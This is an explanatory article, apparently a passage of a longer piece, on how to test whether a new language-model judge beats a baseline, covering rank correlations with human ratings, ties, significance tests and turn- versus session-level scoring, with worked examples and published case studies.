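# Testing whether a new AI judge is better than a baseline: rank correlation with human ratings, random seeds and significance

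## What a paper claims when it says its judge is better

An automatic judge is a program that grades the output of another program, such as a summary, a translation or a chatbot's replies. Older papers call it a metric. The best-known early metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. This works badly for open-ended writing, where a good answer may share almost no wording with the reference. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that such scores also often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. The usual judge today is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It receives the text, a list of criteria and an instruction to grade, and returns either a score for one text or a choice between two.

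Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a language-model judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. By 2025, the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%.

There is no answer key for a good conversation. Human ratings are the closest thing to one, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers use a judge as a stand-in. They compare its verdicts with human ratings because the judge is useful only if it grades roughly as people would. Many researchers skip this check; Yang and colleagues found that of the 679 papers in the sample that used a language-model judge, only 254 compared its verdicts with human ones.

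### The usual experiment

Researchers who do check mostly run the same experiment. They collect some items, say 100 sessions (whole conversations). Several people rate each session, and the average of their ratings becomes the human reference. The new judge and an existing one, the baseline, then score the same sessions. For each judge, the researchers compute the correlation between its scores and the human reference, often using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when the judge puts the sessions in exactly the same order as the people did, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. (Pearson's correlation, which is often reported alongside it, measures how close the scores come to a straight-line relation.) The researchers report the results in a table with the highest figure in bold.

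*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes it as common to tabulate metrics' correlations with human ratings and count the metric with the higher correlation as better. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) had already warned that human ratings are not always reliable, so the correlations may put the metrics in the wrong order.

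*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) presents a judge that turns a conversation into a graph of factual claims and checks each new turn against the graph. The strongest baseline is GPT-4o, prompted with the full conversation history. At the level of whole sessions, the new judge's Spearman correlation with human ratings is 0.73 against GPT-4o's 0.66 on one benchmark (a dataset of rated items used to compare judges), and 0.74 against 0.61 on another. The claim that the new judge is better is based on the gain, which is its correlation minus the baseline's on the same data. The gains here are 0.07 and 0.13, and Shil and Samui report them as significant at p < 0.01. But where no human ratings existed, they had three annotators rate "a randomly sampled subset of conversations", and their description of the data doesn't give the subset's size, which a reader would need to redo the test.

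### MTDEval

*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes a bigger claim and supports it with more data. Pooling the verdicts of several language models tends to work better than asking one, but it costs several times as much. The paper's judge, MTDEval, is a single small model trained to reproduce the pooled verdicts.

Five large models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, chose the better conversation in each of about 11,000 pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose weights stay fixed, converts a conversation into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network converts that list into a quality score. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the five models' recorded preferences as probable as possible. It simultaneously estimates how reliable each of the five is, so that less reliable ones count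 for less. The finished judge takes about 0.10 seconds per conversation, compared with 0.57 for a prompted Llama of the same size.

Tang and colleagues compare MTDEval with 15 baselines: six leading general models, three small open ones and six purpose-built evaluators. Three of their benchmarks ask for a score per item. xDial-IEval holds conversations that people rated from 1 to 5, MT-Bench holds chatbot responses to 80 prompts, and Daily-MTD is a set of everyday conversations which the team built itself and which five language-processing researchers rated. The Spearman correlations look like this for MTDEval, for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-8B, an open general-purpose model of the same size that gets nothing but a prompt:

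| Benchmark | Rated items | MTDEval | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | Gain over Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xDial-IEval | 1,920 | 0.617 | 0.615 | 0.641 | +0.002 |
| MT-Bench | 320 | 0.554 | 0.630 | 0.707 | −0.076 |
| Daily-MTD | 600 | 0.523 | 0.402 | 0.440 | +0.121 |

According to the abstract, the method "outperforms existing baselines across diverse scenarios", and the experiments section reports "significant improvements over open-source baselines". Against this baseline, the table shows a tie, a loss and a win, and the win is on the benchmark the team made. The most favourable evidence therefore comes from conversations and raters the team selected, which is not improper, since someone has to make benchmarks. The win also depends on the choice of correlation coefficient. The gain shrinks from 0.121 to 0.008 with Pearson's correlation, which is 0.662 for the new judge and 0.654 for the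 baseline on the same 600 conversations.

The case for MTDEval is stronger on four benchmarks for judging which of two conversations is better. It agrees with people more often than Qwen3-8B does on all four. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, the figures with ties included are 71% and 62%. So the judge may well be good. But the paper's experiments section and training appendix contain no statistical test, no interval around any correlation and no mention of a seed. The word "significant" can therefore only mean "large", and readers can't tell from the paper which of these gaps would hold up if the experiments were repeated.

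### An invented example

MTDEval is too complicated to make a clear example, so here is a made-up one. A team builds a new judge for chatbot conversations, and people rate 100 sessions. The new judge reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings and the baseline judge reaches 0.45, a gain of 0.07. The two judges correlate at 0.80 with each other. The team tries two more benchmarks and finds gains of 0.02 and 0.12. Because the new judge scores higher on all three benchmarks, the team announces that it is better.

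These numbers are all invented, but the design is common. *MultiTalk* (2026), which introduces a speech model for conversations among several people, compares two language-model judges with a human reference on 100 samples. The judges correlate with the human reference at 0.898 and 0.846, and with each other at 0.847. These correlations are much higher than the invented ones, but the number of items and the table layout are the same.

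### Four things that could have come out differently

Whether the new judge is better depends on which parts of the experiment the team would have to repeat to support that claim. At least four things that contributed to the result could have been different.

The 100 sessions that people rated are a small sample of the thousands that the chatbot has had or will have. Another 100 would give different correlations, perhaps 0.47 for the new judge and 0.49 for the baseline. If the gain is large compared with this sampling noise, the team can conclude that its judge is better on new sessions of the same kind. Small samples are normal here because people have to read every session. *MultiTalk* uses 100 sessions, and *CIRCLED* (2026), a dataset of multi-turn image searches, reports a session-level correlation of 0.65 for its judge based on 50.

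The raters could also have been other people, and a gain that holds up across panels is evidence that the judge is better for other raters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, correlated one judge's scores with the ratings of two panels that had graded the same 1,600 summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, depending on the quality being rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Narayanan measured the level of agreement, not a gain over a baseline, but the differences between the panels are large enough that a gain of 0.07 with one panel may not carry over to another.

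A judge's scores can also vary by chance between runs. A run is one complete pass of a judge, or one training of it, over the same data. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator and so fixes the random choices in training, sampling or splitting data. Scores can shift when MTDEval's small network is retrained from a different random start, or when a prompted model is asked the same question twice. If the new judge beat the baseline in each of several runs, that would support the claim that it wins on a rerun. Some developers do repeat their measurements. For example, Anthropic drew error bars from three repetitions when presenting Bloom, a tool that tests models for specified behaviours with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. The fixed seed in *CIRCLED* only determined which 50 sessions people would rate, so it has no bearing on whether the judge would repeat its scores.

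Finally, the team picked three benchmarks and could have picked others. Only evidence across many tasks supports the conclusion readers usually draw, that the judge will be better on a new task, perhaps their own. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that correlate a model's scores with those of clinical experts. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with the low ones mostly in open-ended counselling and in clinical texts graded on several dimensions at once. Those studies also used different judges and experts, so the task doesn't explain the whole spread. The spread within a single paper is easier to interpret. For example, MTDEval's gains over Qwen3-8B range from −0.076 to +0.121.

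Evidence about one of these ingredients does not help with the others. If the team rated 10,000 sessions instead of 100, it would know almost exactly how the two judges compare on that benchmark, for those raters and in that run, but it would know no more than before about how they compare on a fourth benchmark.

### The statistical terms

A *null hypothesis* is the default explanation that a test tries to rule out. Here it is that the true gain is zero, meaning that both judges correlate equally well with the human reference over all the sessions the 100 could have come from, and the new judge did better on these 100 by chance. This hypothesis concerns only the draw of sessions. The test holds the raters, the run and the benchmark fixed, so it can't show whether the gain depends on them.

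The comparison is *paired* when both judges score the same items. A batch of sessions that are hard to rank lowers both correlations, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the luck. In the example, the judges score the same 100 sessions and their scores correlate with each other at 0.80, so the gain of 0.07 is considerably more informative than it would be if each judge had scored a different 100 sessions.

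A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In the example, the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.20. Graham and Baldwin recommended this test for comparing metrics in 2014, according to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025). A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value above 0.5. The value of 0.20 means that if the judges were equally good, a gap of 0.07 or more in either direction would appear in about one in five samples of 100 sessions. It does not mean that there is a 20% chance the judges are equal. People often misread p-values, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to the misinterpretations.

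A *confidence interval* gives a range instead of a yes-or-no answer. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the gain in the example runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.18, so the new judge could be slightly worse than the baseline or much better. Single correlations are just as imprecise at this sample size. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of steering language models towards better analogies, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.663 between its judge and human raters on 90 items, with a 95% interval from 0.534 to 0.763. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people who see intervals are less likely to say flatly that an effect exists or doesn't, though many are still too certain that the true value lies inside.

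*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If the new judge really is better by 0.07, a test with 100 sessions would come out significant only about one time in four. The team's p-value of 0.20 is therefore no evidence that the two judges are equally good.

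## How Spearman's rank correlation is computed and where ties distort it

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so Pearson's formula comes first. Write x for a session's human score, y for the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The numerator is large when the sessions that people rated above average also have above-average scores from the judge. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Spearman's coefficient, usually written ρ, applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores, counting up from the lowest. Tied sessions each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

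Five sessions are enough to do this by hand:

| Session | Human score | Human rank | Judge score | Judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

B and C tie for ranks 2 and 3 in the human column, so each gets 2.5. The judge used only two scores, so A, B and C each get rank 2, and D and E each get 4.5. The average rank is 3 in both columns. The products of the deviations from this average add up to 7.5, and the squared deviations add up to 9.5 for the human ranks and 7.5 for the judge's. Spearman's correlation is therefore 7.5/√(9.5 × 7.5) = 0.889.

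Textbooks often print a shortcut:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a session's two ranks and n is the number of sessions. In the example Σd² is 2, so the shortcut gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.900. It is exact only when there are no ties. The error here is 0.011, more than half the smallest gain in the invented team's results (0.02), and heavier ties make the error much worse. If the judge had given all five sessions a 4, the proper formula would have no answer, because it would divide zero by zero, but the shortcut would return 0.525. The shortcut assumes that both columns contain the full spread of ranks from 1 to n, so it counts any spread that ties remove as agreement. If the human ratings have no ties, a judge that always gives the same score gets exactly 0.5 from the shortcut, however many sessions there are, which is close to the 0.52 that the invented team's new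 judge got.

Standard statistical software assigns tied scores their average rank. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which reports a competition between judges of long research reports, does the same. When a paper gives only the d² formula, readers need to know how many scores were tied.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau compares sessions two at a time. A pair is concordant if the judge and the people put the same session higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. Call the numbers of such pairs C and D. The usual version for data with ties is tau-b:

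τ = (C − D) / √( (C + D + J)(C + D + H) )

J is the number of pairs tied only in the judge's scores, and H is the number tied only in the human ratings. Pairs tied in both are left out. Five sessions make ten pairs. Six are concordant (A, B and C against D and E), none is discordant, three are tied only in the judge's scores, and one (B with C) is tied in both. So tau-b is 6/√(9 × 6) = 0.816.

Without ties, the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the human ratings is (1 + τ)/2, so a Kendall's tau of 0.4 means 70% of pairs. Tau tends to be lower than Spearman's coefficient on the same data. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.715 and a Kendall correlation of 0.606 between one judge and the average of 16 experts. A Kendall figure from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a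 Spearman figure from another.

Sometimes the gap between the two is a warning. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored emotional-support conversations with a language-model judge and compared the scores with ratings from the people who had taken part. There were 65 conversations, and most of the 1-to-5 ratings of the supporters were 4s and 5s. Because of these ties, the paper gives Kendall's tau next to Spearman's coefficient:

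| Human rating | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter's rating of their own relevance | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Seeker's rating of the supporter's relevance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Seeker's rating of the supporter's empathy | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The fall from 0.40 to 0.15 is unusually large, unlike the fall from 0.30 to 0.20, and it changes which rating the judge appears to track best. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the bunched ratings, and their introduction describes the 0.40 as a d² estimate. If they mean the shortcut formula, much of the 0.40 may be the same artefact that gave the constant judge its 0.525, and Spearman's coefficient with average ranks would probably have been much lower too.

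### Why ties are normal, and what they do to a judge's result

If a judge scores 100 sessions in whole numbers from 1 to 5, some sessions must tie. Even if it gave each score to 20 sessions, 19% of all pairs would tie. If it gave 60 fours, 30 fives and 10 threes, which is closer to how judges behave, 45% would tie. Human reference ratings have fewer ties because the average of three raters can fall between whole numbers.

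Language-model judges tend to give scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the responses that people had preferred nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, found that two Qwen3 judges gave scores clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the 1-to-10 scale. A finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs of similar responses tied.

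On average, ties raise a judge's correlation if it would otherwise have guessed the order, and lower it if it could have ranked the sessions correctly. The judge in the five-session table never put a worse session above a better one. Its Spearman correlation is 0.889 rather than 1 only because it tied sessions that people had separated. If it had broken its ties by guessing, with A, B and C getting ranks 1 to 3 and D and E getting 4 and 5, both in random order, its correlation would average 0.769. If it could tell the sessions apart and ranked them correctly, it would reach 0.975. It couldn't reach 1 without ties, because people tied B and C. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, gives this cap on the coefficient as one reason for not computing it on small groups of ratings.

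Landesberg's results suggest that the losses can be large. Across 7,000 pairs of responses, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better, instead of comparing its separate scores, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Among the pairs that the separate scores had tied but the reference labels had not, GPT-5 picked a winner 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. It could tell many of these responses apart, but its separate scores didn't reflect this. Pairwise questions can also produce ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges of search relevance and found that between 24% and 45% of comparisons were ties because the model's preference flipped when the two texts swapped places.

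Another remedy keeps the single score but calculates it differently. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and researchers usually take the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) takes the probability-weighted average. If a judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for one session, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 for another, the usual method ties them at 4, while the weighted average separates them into 4.4 and 3.6.

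If the new judge outputs decimals and the baseline outputs whole numbers, some of the gain may come from the number format, which the baseline could have matched by also outputting decimals. Each judge's tie rate is easy to compute and would let readers check for this. Ties aren't always a problem. *Street-Level AI* (2025) broke the ties in rankings of households at random ten times, and the resulting rankings all correlated above 0.98 with each other.

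### When Pearson and Spearman disagree

Pearson's correlation doesn't depend on the units or starting point of a scale, so doubling every score or adding 10 leaves it unchanged. It does depend on the distances between scores, so it falls if the relation is curved, and a single extreme item can change it a lot. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the scores. Kendall's tau also ignores how many places apart two sessions are. Swapping neighbours therefore carries the same penalty at the top of the ranking as in the middle, and a session far from its proper place adds one unit of penalty for each session it wrongly passes. Spearman's coefficient squares the displacement, so one big misplacement lowers it more than several small ones.

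The standard illustration comes from *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014). The items were whole translation systems entered in the Spanish-to-English task of the WMT-12 translation competition, and the judges were two older metrics, AMBER and TerrorCat. Both had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the human scores, the joint highest in the task, but their Pearson correlations were 0.881 for AMBER and 0.971 for TerrorCat. Most of the difference came from the system that people had scored lowest.

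Graham and Baldwin take this as a sign that Pearson's correlation is more sensitive, and they prefer it. That seems right if users care how bad the worst system is. But it is uncomfortable that one system accounts for most of a 0.09 gap, and the usual argument for ranks is that they keep odd absolute scores from having this effect. The choice would be hard to settle in general, so it is sensible to report both coefficients and look at the scatter plot when they differ.

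The same disagreement explains why MTDEval's gain on its own team's benchmark nearly vanished under Pearson's correlation. The baseline, Qwen3-8B, reached only 0.402 with Spearman's correlation but 0.654 with Pearson's. A judge that spots the few terrible conversations and gives nearly all the others the same score would produce this pattern, because the terrible ones raise Pearson's correlation while the ties lower Spearman's. This explanation is a guess, but measuring tie rates would test it.

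### Giving credit for ties

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and the people agree, where a tie counts as correct only if both the judge and the people tie. In the five-session example it is 7 out of 10, from the six concordant pairs plus the pair B and C. It can rank judges quite differently from a correlation, as the readability scores in Chen and colleagues show. The last column below gives the accuracy without ties, calculated from tau as (1 + τ)/2.

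| Judge | Spearman | Kendall | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUNLP | 0.520 | 0.383 | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| IITBHU | 0.460 | 0.361 | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.401 | 0.322 | 44.2% | 66.1% |
| RSLIR | 0.398 | 0.277 | 63.4% | 63.9% |

IITBHU has higher correlations than RSLIR on both measures, but its accuracy is 8 points lower. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model used as a baseline, has the same Spearman correlation as RSLIR but an accuracy below 50%. Ties explain these differences between correlation and accuracy. The SCUNLP team scored about twenty criteria separately and combined them with weights, which left no ties, and its accuracy is almost exactly what one would expect from its tau.

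*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) argues for this kind of accuracy in machine translation, where human ratings contain many real ties because several systems often translate a sentence equally well. Tau-b gives a metric no credit for recognising these ties. It can also overstate a metric's quality when researchers compute tau separately for each source sentence and average the results, as they often do. If the metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau is undefined for that sentence, and dropping it from the average removes a case on which the metric might have done badly.

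Plain accuracy would be unfair in the other direction, because a metric that outputs long decimals almost never produces a tie and so could hardly ever match a human one. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added *tie calibration*, which counts differences below a threshold as ties and searches for the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy. For example, a judge that scores the five sessions 2.1, 3.0, 3.1, 4.2 and 4.9 has an accuracy of 9 out of 10, because it separates B from C, which the humans tied. With a threshold of 0.2, it gets all ten pairs right. In their experiments, crediting and calibrating ties changed the order of the metrics.

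The resulting number needs careful interpretation because the score an uninformative metric gets depends on the data. On English-to-German translations from WMT-24, a metric that gave all translations of a sentence the same score still reached 0.429 by matching the ties in the human ratings. BLEU reached 0.431, and the best metric reached 0.542.

### Correlating differences

Pairwise accuracy also treats a pair that differs by one small slip like a pair that differs by a disaster. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed a measure that keeps the sizes. For every two translations of the same sentence, take the difference between their human scores (Δx) and the difference between their metric scores (Δy). Then pool the pairs from all sentences and compute Pearson's correlation. Each pair enters in both orders, so the differences average zero and the formula shortens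 to

ΣΔxΔy / √( ΣΔx² × ΣΔy² )

No correct ranking of metrics is known, so Dilanni and Deutsch tested the new measure on cases where the right result seems clear. One is a deliberately handicapped metric that is given the translation but not the source sentence. Tie-calibrated accuracy ranked it 6th of 26, and the new measure ranked it 16th. Another case treats new human annotations of the WMT-23 data as metrics. For English to German, the new measure ranked the two sets of annotations 1st and 2nd, and accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th. Dilanni and Deutsch also built artificial metrics that each detected one type of error perfectly. The new measure's scores for these metrics correlated at 0.74 with how heavily annotators penalised each error, compared with 0.30 for accuracy, which followed the number of errors more closely.

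These checks favour the new measure if one accepts that large errors should dominate. But like Pearson's correlation, the measure can be distorted by one extreme score. It also needs several outputs for the same input, which the invented team doesn't have because its 100 sessions are unrelated. If the team took differences between all of them, it would get the ordinary Pearson correlation, as the paper's appendix proves.

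### What a rank correlation cannot show

The judge in the five-session table scores sessions too high. Its average score is 4.4, compared with 3.4 for the human ratings, and it gave a 4 to a session that people rated 2. If a developer had used it to flag every session below 3, it would have flagged none. Subtracting 1 from all its scores would cut its average error from 1.0 to 0.4 points but would not change Spearman's, Pearson's or Kendall's coefficients.

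Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, a study of judges that favour their own output, separate these faults with a regression. Leaving out its other terms, it reads

judge's score = a + b × human score + error

If the judge's score is modeled as a + b × the human rating, constant leniency raises a, and a compressed scale, where the judge's scores move less than people's do, gives a b below 1. Neither changes the correlation, as long as b is positive. Compression does matter when the judge rounds to whole numbers, because scores that were close together can become ties.

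Researchers who need the scores themselves to be right have to measure agreement as well. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found 36 judges with a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 passed a second test based on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same label beyond what chance would produce. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data-visualisation agents, uses a form of intraclass correlation that drops when one rater consistently gives higher scores than the other. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) counts the sessions on which two ratings differ by at most one point. This count is easy to understand but also easy to score well on. The generous judge is within one point of the people on four of the five sessions, and so is a judge that gives every session a 4.

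## What is scored: turns, sessions or whole systems

Suppose several chatbots have each held many conversations, and both people and a judge have scored them. A researcher can compute at least four different Spearman correlations from these scores, and they can differ a lot, even in sign. Papers tend to call whichever one they report "the" correlation with human judgement.

In the table, h is a human score, m is the judge's score, and ρ(h, m) is Spearman's coefficient. A turn is one reply in a conversation.

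| Level | Formula | Use of the judge that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | ρ(hₜ, mₜ) over all turns t | Finding bad replies in a log |
| Sessions | ρ(hₛ, mₛ) over all sessions s | Finding bad conversations in mixed traffic |
| Within groups | (1/G) Σ ρ_g, where ρ_g is ρ(h, m) inside group g | Picking the best of several answers to one prompt, or the worst sessions of one chatbot |
| Systems | ρ(h̄ₖ, m̄ₖ) over systems k, where h̄ₖ and m̄ₖ are system k's average scores | Deciding which chatbot is better |

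G is the number of groups. A group is usually either all the answers to one prompt or all the sessions of one system.

### How pooling misleads

Take two chatbots, A and B, with three sessions each:

| Session | Human rank | Judge rank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | 2 | 3 |
| A3 | 3 | 1 |
| B1 | 4 | 5 |
| B2 | 5 | 6 |
| B3 | 6 | 4 |

There are no ties, so the d² shortcut is exact. The squared rank differences add up to 12 over all six sessions, so the pooled correlation is 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. Within each chatbot's three sessions they add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The average ranks are 2 for A and 5 for B in both columns, so the system-level correlation is 1.

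Counting pairs shows where the 0.66 comes from. Nine of the 15 pairs compare a session of A with a session of B, and the judge orders all nine correctly. The other six compare two sessions of the same chatbot, and the judge orders only two of them correctly. A developer can therefore rely on this judge to choose between A and B, but to find B's worst conversations, it would be better to reverse the judge's ranking.

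Pooling answers from different prompts can also give a good judge a low correlation. For example, humans might rank three answers to an easy prompt 4, 5 and 6, and three answers to a hard prompt 1, 2 and 3. A judge that is more generous to answers on hard prompts might rank the easy ones 1, 2 and 3 and the hard ones 4, 5 and 6. Its rank correlation with the human ratings is 1 within each prompt but −0.54 over all six answers.

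The invented team avoids the first problem because its 100 sessions all come from one chatbot. Most public datasets mix several.

### From single replies to whole conversations

Early judges of dialogue mostly scored one reply at a time. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, collected human ratings of both replies and whole conversations, and researchers still use their dataset, FED. It has 124 conversations: 40 between a person and the chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people, one of whom played the system. Five crowdworkers rated three replies from each conversation and then the conversation as a whole. (A later paper lists 125 conversations, but the original count of 1,364 conversation-level data points on 11 questions works out to 124.)

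The judge that came with the dataset, also called FED, uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit threads. It computes how likely DialoGPT is to continue a conversation with remarks like "Wow! Very interesting" and "That's really boring". For overall impression, the judge's best correlation was 0.209 for replies and 0.443 for whole conversations.

It would be natural to conclude that the judge understands conversations better than replies. The average human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, suggest another explanation:

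| Overall impression | Mitsuku | Meena | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Whole conversations | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |

People rated Meena's replies above those of humans, but rated humans' whole conversations above Meena's. The gaps between the three speakers' average ratings also depend on the unit. Suppose that ratings within each system have a standard deviation of one point, which is large for averages of five people's ratings on this scale. A judge that only identified the speaker and gave every item that speaker's average rating would then have a Pearson correlation with the human ratings of 0.53 for whole conversations and 0.17 for replies. These figures depend on the assumed spread, and they are Pearson rather than Spearman correlations. Still, much of the difference between 0.209 and 0.443 could come from mixing a weak chatbot, a strong one and humans.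 Calculating correlations within each of the three would test this.

A year later, *DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a judge for whole conversations. It treats each utterance as a node in a graph and links it to the utterances around it, with the type of link depending on who spoke and who spoke first. It then averages over the nodes to arrive at a single score. The network is trained to score real conversations higher than damaged copies, for example copies with one utterance swapped for a line from another conversation. On FED, DynaEval reached 0.482 for conversations and 0.264 for replies. Judges designed for single replies can score a conversation only if their reply scores are combined, for instance by averaging, and the best of the three that Zhang and colleagues tried this way reached 0.288.

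DynaEval's lead over the FED judge on whole conversations was thus 0.039, which is too small to establish with 124 conversations. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) then ran 23 judges on ten datasets, using the released models where they could. On the same FED conversations, DynaEval scored 0.547 and the FED judge 0.320, a lead of 0.227. The FED judge's score was 0.123 lower than the one Mehri had published a year earlier, which was the best of four model versions. A baseline's score can evidently change by more than the invented team's whole gain when someone else runs it or uses a different version. A fair comparison therefore requires rerunning both judges on the same data and stating their versions.

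Good results on FED also carried over poorly to another dataset, DSTC9, which has 2,200 conversations between real users and recent chatbots. When Yeh and colleagues tested judges on it, none got above 0.140 at session level, and DynaEval got 0.101. In *FineD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) averaged three scores, for coherence, likability and depth of topic. The average correlated at 0.66 with overall human ratings on FED and at 0.23 on DSTC9. They point to noisier human ratings in DSTC9 and to its longer conversations, which average 28 utterances against 13 in FED and had to be cut to fit the model. A third reason may be that DSTC9 has no easy contrast between chatbots and humans.

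### A session-level check from 2026

A language model can now read a whole transcript at once, so it can score a session directly instead of combining scores for each reply. *Psy-Chronicle* (Gou, 2026) used this kind of judge on simulated counselling. The project generated 1,248 sessions for 100 imaginary students. Each student has a semester of dated, connected events, such as a failed midterm that leads to insomnia weeks later, and attends one counselling session for each event.

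To compare this corpus with existing ones, Gou drew one session from each of 100 clients in every corpus. GPT-4o read each full transcript and gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, empathy, guidance and coherence. It also filled in a 12-item questionnaire from the client's point of view on the working alliance, meaning how far client and counsellor agree on goals and tasks and trust each other. Two people with psychology degrees and at least two years of relevant work then rated the same 100 sessions from Gou's corpus and 100 from MusPsy, an earlier multi-session corpus. They didn't know which corpus a session came from or how GPT-4o had scored it.

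| | Gou's corpus | MusPsy |
|---|---|---|
| Four basic qualities, GPT-4o | 4.95 | 4.99 |
| Four basic qualities, experts | 4.74 | 4.80 |
| Working alliance, GPT-4o | 4.22 | 4.36 |
| Working alliance, experts | 4.15 | 4.31 |
| Session-level Spearman, basic qualities | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Session-level Spearman, working alliance | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Gou computed the correlations separately for each corpus, so a difference in quality between the two corpora can't inflate them. Correlations of 0.45 to 0.57 are therefore harder to reach than a pooled figure of the same size.

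The spread of the scores is more worrying. Across sessions, the basic average had a standard deviation of 0.38 for the experts and 0.09 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would produce roughly this spread, and its average of 4.95, if it gave about four in five sessions full marks on everything and took one point off the rest. Such scores would identify the lower fifth of sessions but would not rank the others. Ties on that scale would also cap GPT-4o's Spearman correlation at about 0.7, so the 0.48 would understate how much it noticed, though its scores would be no more useful than 0.48 suggests.

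Gou concludes that the experts preserve the judge's ranking of the corpora but agree with it only moderately on single sessions. The moderate agreement on sessions is well supported, but the claim about ranking rests on only two corpora, so a random ranking would match the experts' half the time. The experts' own ranking is also uncertain on the basic qualities, where the gap between the corpora is 0.06. With a standard deviation of 0.38 and 100 sessions per corpus, that gap is about one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The gap on the working alliance is larger, at 0.16, and GPT-4o and the experts agree on its direction.

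### Why many turns are not many observations

Rating replies instead of whole conversations gives more ratings without collecting more conversations. FED has 372 rated replies from 124 conversations. But the three replies from one conversation share a user, a topic and a chatbot, so if one is poor, the others probably are too. The third rating therefore adds less information than a rating from a new conversation would.

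Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of items per cluster, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two items from the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would be equally informative. For replies grouped by conversation, this is the number of replies if the ICC is 0 and the number of conversations if the ICC is 1, because further replies in the same conversation then add no information.

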